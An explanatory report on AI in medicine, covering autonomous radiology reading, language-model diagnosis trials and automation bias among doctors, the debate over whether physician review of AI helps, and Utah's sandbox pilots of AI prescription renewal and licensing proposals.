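Most screening images are normal, so normal scans are the obvious ones to try reading without a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Health system leaders who share this view say regulations prevent them from doing so. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit won approval in 2022 for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal.

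David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of New York City, makes a narrower claim in *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists. He says AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans from low-risk patients. Taken literally, that figure is little evidence of safety, because a program that called every scan normal would be right about all the negative ones. A hospital needs to know how many of the scans that the software calls normal are actually abnormal. MASAI can't show this either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

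Payment and liability rules keep radiologists signing reports. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. An American hospital that let software read alone would lose income on publicly insured patients, even if the FDA had authorised the software and its readings were excellent. Sedasys faced a similar payment problem. Aristidou (2026), in *Reconfiguring work*, notes that radiologists also remain legally responsible for the accuracy of their reports in most jurisdictions.

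These rules can change faster than the profession can retrain. AuntMinnie's *The John Henry Generation*, an opinion piece, predicts that AI will first double-check radiologists and then read alone, starting at night and in emergency departments, where radiologists are hardest to find. In Abbott's terms this would be a division of labour, but the software would make the first diagnosis on every scan, because it would have to look at all of them to decide which were normal.

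### Why hospitals still want radiologists

The most common explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. By Mousa's figures, they spend only 36% of their time on reading, and the rest goes on things like talking to patients, teaching and administration. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that when software takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others. This explains why the profession would survive but not why it grew, since hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists if software did all the reading and nothing else changed.

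Demand explains the growth better. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and AI itself made some scans cheaper and faster to produce. The number of radiologists grew much more slowly. Most of the software has not saved them much reading. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which findings are real. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere.

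The effect of liability is harder to assess. Nobody knows who would be liable if software missed a cancer with no radiologist involved, so hospitals have good reason not to go first. But this uncertainty and the payment rules only matter if software can read scans well enough to work alone. Few tools could in 2016, so these barriers had little to do with the outcome then. They matter much more now, and for simple cases they may already be the main thing protecting the radiologist's role.

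The shortage also helps explain why radiologists, despite their complaints, adopted AI while anaesthesiologists never adopted Sedasys. Anaesthesiologists lost a fee each time Sedasys did the sedation, whereas radiologists who use AI still sign the report and get paid for it. In a department with a backlog of unread scans, software that reduces the number of readings doesn't eliminate anyone's job, though that could change if the backlog cleared.

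Trainees may be the first to notice the effects of AI, because the simple cases they learn from are the ones software can best take over. Even so, the number of training posts is increasing, which is the opposite of what Lovett fears for other professions.

### Radiographers

Radiographers, called radiologic technologists in the United States, position patients and operate the scanners. Traditionally, only doctors have interpreted the images, but in Britain some radiographers with extra training already write reports on X-rays. Aristidou expects AI to move more work from doctors to radiographers. If software can take measurements and sort scans by urgency, a radiographer rather than a radiologist may be able to supervise it. Doctors in other specialties could also read the software's findings without waiting for a radiologist's opinion.

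Radiographers seem fairly relaxed about AI. In *R-AI-diographers*, Stogiannos, Walsh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,206 of them in 37 European countries in the summer of 2023. About 80% agreed that AI would only ever assist them, and almost as many expected their roles and professional identity to change. On job opportunities, 32.3% expected more, 30.1% fewer and 32.6% about the same. Walsh and colleagues (2025) analysed the 322 British respondents separately and found that 81.2% thought AI would not replace them, though many worried about losing skills by relying on it. More than half of the British group had never knowingly used AI, so these answers are mostly guesses, and the technology has changed a great deal since.

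Radiographers are also in short supply in some places. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. They run programmes that train people for such jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage, but the figures come from a labour market data company.

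The boundary could move soonest in breast screening. Specially trained radiographers in Britain already read mammograms alongside doctors. If a British programme adopted the Swedish method, most mammograms would need only one human reader, who could be a radiographer and so cost less to employ. The Swedish results come from radiologists, so the programme would first need to show that radiographers do as well with the same software.

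## Language models that diagnose, and whether a supervising doctor helps

Radiology software starts with a finished image, but a general doctor usually starts with less, such as a patient who keeps falling over, and must decide what to ask, examine and test before naming the disease. Abbott calls this work diagnosis and inference, and doctors' authority mostly rests on it. Language models can now do much of it, at least for simulated patients, and some score higher than doctors. Much of the dispute in medicine is now about whether a doctor's review improves or worsens a model's diagnosis.

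### Diagnosing a case step by step

Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. Testing AI this way leaves out a large part of a doctor's skill, choosing which facts to look for. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) included that skill in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by turning 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

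A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases only the findings that the doctor or program asks for. If either orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. At first it answered "Not Available", but that gave away which lines of inquiry were wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. Another model grades the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same care as the true one. Each visit costs $300, and test costs come from a large American health system's price list.

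Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the work for consistency.

DoNews' *Top Journal Vindicates "AI Doctors"* (2026) describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the panel, raised nerve damage as a possibility, ordered several tests and gave a vague mixture of causes as its diagnosis. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's past stomach surgery and lack of fruit, then confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test.

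In the 2025 tests, MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,397. On its own, o3 got 78.6% at $7,850, so MAI-DxO mainly saved money. Physicians got 20% at $2,963. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that these physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues as they would at work.

The version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 addressed part of that objection. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly, against 36% for general doctors who could use reference materials. Doctors without them scored 22%, according to Park (2026) in the Korean report *Better than a Doctor*. Textbooks and web searches therefore helped doctors considerably but closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. On more typical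 cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Park adds a criticism from the news site TechCrunch, that hospitals would send the hardest cases to specialists or a team. This is a good reason not to treat 83% against 36% as a comparison with the best care available, though it applies less to the emergency cases, which generalists do see.

Other studies have found weaknesses that an accuracy score can hide. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the diseases that could explain the early findings. Doctors need that list most at the start, when a wrong guess can lead them to send a patient home by mistake.

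Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended, according to Cheng (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*. MAI-DxO's results suggest that careful instructions can prevent much of this extra cost. However, all the teaching cases end in a diagnosis, so they don't measure how often a system would order tests for someone who only needed a few days' rest.

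### Trials of doctors with a model

The first well-known trial of doctors working with a language model took place in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a random half could also use GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

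Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points more than the doctors without it (2 to 30), though this unexpected result rests on only 18 answers, three for each case. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though it could apparently do the task better than they could.

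Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had not known how to prompt the model well, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt. The physicians may also have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Doctors gained more from GPT-4 in a trial about managing patients' care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and half of the physicians used the model. Those with it scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The review cautions that differences in the tasks, available information or scoring could explain why this trial found a benefit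 and the first did not.

More recent trials have examined what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one conducted in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious mistakes in three of the six recommendations.

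Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included planted mistakes scored 73.3%. After adjustment the gap was 14 points (8.3 to 19.7). This gap is averaged over six cases, and in three of them both groups had good advice. If the mistakes did no harm in those three, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations and had been trained to doubt them, so this is strong evidence that training alone doesn't make people reliable checkers.

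The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they had been unaided, although correct advice helped them greatly.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial that tried to help physicians tell good advice from bad. In the trial, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained mistakes in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (1.4 to 13.9). Because the warnings relied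 on other language models, the result also raises the possibility that a second model would check the advice better than a doctor.

Doctors may defer less readily in practice than they do in these trials. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't did little better than chance. The researchers concluded that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. But the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, which would have avoided its mistakes but also missed its good advice.

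### When a doctor's check improves the result

Whether checking helps depends on three quantities. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its right answers. Then:

accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *o*) + *c*(1 − *a*)

The pair beats the AI alone only if the errors that the doctor corrects outnumber the right answers that the doctor spoils:

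*c*(1 − *a*) > *o* × *a*

Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 patients and gets 80 right, about what MAI-DxO scored on the emergency cases. If a supervising doctor overrides 10% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its errors, the doctor loses 8 right answers and gains 6. That leaves 78 right, two fewer than the AI alone. To match the AI, the doctor would have to correct 8 of the 20 errors, or 40%.

The required share rises quickly as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil:

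| AI's accuracy | Share of errors the doctor must correct if 10% of right answers are overridden | The same if 5% are overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | impossible | 95% |

If an AI is 95% accurate, a doctor who overrides a tenth of its right answers adds 9.5 errors per 100 cases and has only 5 to correct. A doctor who rarely overrides the AI can still help. If the AI is 80% accurate, a doctor who overrides 2% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its errors would raise accuracy to 84.4%.

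The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't. A doctor's rescue might stop a hospital from sending home someone with a heart attack, while a wrong override might only lead to an unnecessary blood test. In the example with 6 rescues and 8 wrong overrides, checking would still be worthwhile if a rescue prevented at least a third more harm than a wrong override caused.

The doctor and AI together scored 78%, which is worse than the AI alone but far better than the 47% that doctors scored alone on the emergency cases. A hospital that legally needs a doctor's signature is choosing between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, so the AI's solo score matters much less to that choice.

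Nobody has good estimates of *c* and *o* for ordinary practice. The trials mostly report overall scores, and physicians in the Goh trial consulted a chatbot as they worked instead of reviewing a finished answer. The trials with planted mistakes show that *c* can be low. Doctors who worry about looking dependent, as Almog's freelancers did, would probably override the AI more often, raising *o*. Both can change over time. If working with AI weakens doctors' own skills, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested and later studies mostly did not confirm, *c* will fall while the doctor's formal responsibility stays the same.

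### The argument for leaving the doctor out

Medical organisations mostly assume that a doctor should stay in charge. Advisory Board (2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, and the American College of Physicians both want AI kept in a "supportive role". In *A Giant Leap*, Wachter predicted that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care, while AI alone would be medicine's "economy class".

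Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued the reverse in the medical journal *JAMA* on 17 August 2026. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks:

- getting the relevant information from a patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
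- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease.

They expect the gap to widen because models are improving quickly and doctors who use them may lose skill. They argue that when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so a doctor who checks its work is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They think AI could be ready to work alone on some real medical tasks, and maybe many, by 2030.

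Emanuel is an oncologist and former White House health adviser. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, so both could profit if they are right.

The arithmetic doesn't support the claim about pairs in every case. As the example with rare overrides showed, a doctor's check can help even when the AI is more accurate than doctors, provided they can recognise when it is wrong. The evidence so far suggests that they often can't. Goh's results are consistent with the claim, as is Agarwal and colleagues' experimental finding that radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions. As models get more accurate, doctors will have fewer errors to correct, so the claim is likely to hold more often.

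BMJ Future Health's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. The theorem is an expectation rather than a mathematical result. It was reasonable when computers were good at different things from doctors, but it becomes less reasonable as a model comes to cover most of what the doctor knows.

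### Whyte's reply

The AMA published its own framework the same week, written with the Digital Medicine Society. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the framework lists human connection and clinical judgment among doctors' lasting responsibilities. Asked about the *JAMA* article, AMA chief executive John Whyte said that carrying out a diagnostic test isn't in itself practising medicine. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

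Medicine does involve more than diagnosis, if that is what Whyte meant, and the *JAMA* article covers only what it calls cognitive tasks. But the article claims that AI can decide which tests to order and what the results mean, and doctors have always regarded both as medicine. American state laws generally treat diagnosing disease as practising medicine. Taken literally, Whyte's answer would also weaken the profession's position, because if diagnostic work fell outside medicine, companies could sell it without a doctor's involvement, as they already sell autorefractors.

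The chest pain example is a better argument than it may look because of the physical care patients need, rather than any objection they might have to a machine. Someone has to attach the electrodes for a heart tracing, take blood, and act within minutes if the heart stops, but whoever does this doesn't also have to make the diagnosis. epocrates, a medical reference service, makes a similar point in its summary of the *JAMA* article. Physical procedures will keep clinicians involved, so the open questions are which of their mental tasks go to AI and who is responsible for them.

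### From simulated cases to real patients

The strongest objection to the *JAMA* article is that its evidence comes largely from tests on paper. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 of the studies used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

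In Microsoft's simulations, the Gatekeeper supplied physical examination findings in medical language to anyone who asked. In a clinic, someone has to notice that a belly is rigid or that a patient is too short of breath to finish a sentence, and describe it accurately. De Dombal's program for abdominal pain relied on doctors to do this. Patients also forget things, leave out embarrassing facts and describe the same pain differently to different people, so a system that asks good questions when the answers come from a tidy case file may get poor answers from a patient.

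Some studies have come closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that used real patient records from a Boston emergency department. In one case, the model correctly suspected a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency cases. The records had the gaps and distractions of real cases, but the model read notes that hospital staff had already written.

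A Google chatbot went further and took medical histories directly from 98 real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This result is encouraging for the first of the five tasks in the *JAMA* article. But the study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and received funding from Google's parent company. With only 98 patients, it could easily have missed a serious problem that affects one in a hundred.

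The history-taking study also provides little evidence of how patients would have fared without the physicians watching. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigns patients to AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor with AI, and tracks what happens to them. None of the trials described here of doctors using models did this. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulations did not establish any effect on patients' health.

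### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what AI produces, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Even if that review doesn't make diagnoses more accurate, it gives an injured patient a licensed, insured person to hold responsible. This is probably the best argument for keeping a doctor involved. But a doctor who signs dozens of diagnoses a day, most of them correct, becomes liable for the few that are wrong, and the trials suggest doctors are poor at spotting those.

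Regulators could instead judge the software directly. Axios reports that, in the same week as the *JAMA* article, the FDA released a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. This would test whether the software is competent but would not decide who pays when competent software makes a mistake. Emanuel and his co-authors themselves call for urgent work on liability, regulation and payment.

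Payment may delay autonomous AI care for as long as liability does. epocrates notes that the payment system has no category for care delivered without a clinician. Sedasys met a similar obstacle in endoscopy clinics, and software that reads scans alone would meet one in radiology.

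## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

The *JAMA* article predicted that AI would be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030. Utah has already started a trial of one such task, prescription renewal. Patients can request a renewal from Doctronic's AI system, and if the trial goes well, doctors will stop checking each one in advance. The service went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the service to be suspended immediately, and the state refused the next day.

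### How Utah set the rules aside

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, and let it run a regulatory sandbox. The office can agree to set a rule aside for one company's product while it monitors the results. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the work must also sign the agreement. For medicine, that is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

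Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot, which by the company's count had handled more than 14 million chats, and sold video visits with doctors for $39. It signed its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

Authorising a renewal without a licence is still unlawful in Utah, but under the agreement the Division promises not to take action against Doctronic for it. It makes a similar promise to doctors whose names go on the renewals, as long as they do nothing else and have no contact with the patient. The office tells patients in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise to doctors. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

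### What the system may renew

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. The system then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else the patient takes, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. If they don't, or if they conflict, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to a doctor.

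The system covers about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and some blood thinners, but not controlled substances or injections. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The agreement sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
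- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must report how often its doctors reach the same decision as the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. The first phase also covered only 250 patients across 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among those 250, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, because a system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. The office later changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move.

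### The Board's letter and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent its letter on 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants). The directors of the Division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The Board mainly argued that a refill is a medical decision. It wrote that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic had described refills to the state as repetitive administrative tasks. In Abbott's terms, the two disagreed about how much inference a refill involves, and a profession's claim to work is weak when the work involves very little inference.

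The officials replied that the AI asks the same questions a doctor would and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The second point was true only of the first phase, and the pilot is meant to test whether that review can end.

The first point is stronger, because doctors often don't do what the Board described. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the AI office noted that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. The office cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Without the AI, these patients may get no reassessment, or no drug.

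But the memo also supports the Board. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well and answer every question honestly, and the system would have no reason to stop a drug that has become unsafe. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service treats.

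The office still decided not to require access to the patient's medical record for renewal. Doctronic would instead recommend that patients grant access or have a free video visit, and would note the reason if they declined. One reason the office gave was that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it asked for recent laboratory results before the system renewed three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a blood test soon after the first refill of a diuretic.

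### Consultation, money and the Board's powers

The Board also complained that it had heard about the pilot only once it was running. Its letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, though it had been signed more than two months earlier. The officials didn't dispute the complaint. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that the company had adopted many of their changes. That is a reasonable answer on safety, but it also means the state chose which doctors to ask.

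The Board wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients, but it offered no evidence. The officials replied that the state had no financial interest in any company. Doctronic does have a financial interest, and its own doctors were checking its system's work. Doctors also have a financial stake if patients must pay for a visit to get a refill.

Finally, the officials reminded the Board that its role is advisory. In a footnote, they added that under the state's open meetings law, letters like this should come only out of public meetings. They wouldn't suspend the pilot but invited the Board to look at the data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. This role resembles what Abbott called advisory jurisdiction.

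The Board has still had some influence. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised particular drugs, the office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. The office also asked for extra questions about bleeding before the system renews blood thinners.

The office itself found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It asked Doctronic to drop the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. According to the office's FAQ, companies in the sandbox must now carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or self-insure.

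### The first results

The state published five months of data in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
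| Recommended renewal | 72 | Agreed with 66, wanted more information on 6 |
| Passed to a doctor | 28 | Agreed with 19, thought 9 overcautious |

The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones and approved most of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations.

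The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks. If the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it, even though a second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss anything it failed to ask about. Like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, they were also reviewing recommendations that were usually right, so in some cases they may have agreed with the AI out of deference.

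High agreement is also easy to reach when most requests are fine. If doctors would approve 95 of every 100 refills, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every dangerous case. In a June letter to the Board, the American College of Physicians (2026) made the related argument that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and urged the Board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence supported them.

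The AI office's best answer is that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which it reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Board. Comparing the AI with doctors is sensible, since the specialists who judged MYCIN's plans also disagreed about the best treatment. But the slides gave no rates, and some disagreements are more serious than others. A program that misses a drug interaction may be making a much more serious mistake than two doctors who disagree about whether to order a blood test. The office rated the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

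About three months into the pilot, the office wrote on its Doctronic agreement page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways to make the system misbehave, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic justifies the service by citing 125,000 American deaths a year that it attributes to people not taking their medicines. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost, which a quicker renewal can't fix.

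In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, and the office had commissioned an independent review of the data. The 12-month agreement ended in October. Renewal isn't automatic, and the office says it has to decide whether to continue.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Other companies have followed Doctronic into the sandbox. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and it must hand the patient over to a clinician if they show signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. The state announced three more pilots in October 2026. Among them, August AI will also handle refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women, which is physical therapists' work.

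The third, Nolla Health, goes further than any of the refill services because its system makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. Adults with mild or moderate acne send photos of their face and answer questions, and the system picks one of several treatments that doctors approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In Abbott's terms, the system handles diagnosis, inference and treatment for one minor condition, although the inference is mostly rule-following.

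The three prescribing pilots with published terms differ most in what counts as success:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
| Doctors approve each prescription | 250 per group of drugs | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
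| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests. Its 97% rate, which counts the second doctor, would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The comparison is rough, because Legion's drug list is much narrower and the companies may measure agreement differently. But it suggests that the office has become stricter since it signed its first agreement, or that it would have had trouble justifying a threshold in advance.

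Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke notes that a state can waive only its own rules. Federal law may treat Nolla's system as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and may limit prescribing to licensed humans. The AI office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves both questions open.

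Utah's two best-known health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also signed on in October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state is bringing in outside evaluators too (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The AI office told the Board that it had about 40 more proposals to assess.

### A licence for software

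A sandbox agreement is temporary, so companies that want to stay in business need permanent permission, possibly a licence. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license the people who practise medicine. Whether an AI system counts as a device or a practitioner therefore determines whether the federal government or a state regulates it.

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, wants states to regulate clinical AI. Its model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), describes clinical AI as a professional service and would create a new type of licensed provider, with the licence held by the company. Licences would begin with a two-year provisional period, and states would have to decide on complete applications within 90 days. Companies would need malpractice insurance, private insurers would have to recognise the new providers, and some damages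 would be capped during the provisional period. Licences could cover fully autonomous AI, even for critical illness.

The act is openly aimed at the professions. According to its summary, any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote, so that decisions don't reflect "professional turf wars". The governor would appoint a board of nine, including four clinicians, who would need two other members' votes to pass a restriction. In the bill itself, however, the board only advises a state official, who has the final say on licences, so its doctors would be in much the same position as Utah's Medical Licensing Board.

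An Iowa bill, *House Study Bill 766*, uses the same name for the new kind of provider. The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a draft of the text from ALEC, a network of conservative state legislators. *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents health workers, reports that nurses and doctors oppose the legislation because they fear it would weaken protections for patients.

A licence could also demand more than this. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, and that language models don't fit that system well. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes an alternative modelled on doctors' careers. The AI would retake updated tests every year, each hospital would decide which tasks it could do there, and "digital boards"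 would hear complaints and could put it on probation. But probation works on doctors partly because they fear losing their livelihood, so with software the penalty would have to fall on the company.

### The AMA and the federal government

The AMA has adopted a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* In March 2026, the AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which cites Doctronic, proposed model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. It also aimed to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI. The policy that delegates adopted in June called for AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, according to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). It also asked the AMA to study the idea of licensing AI.

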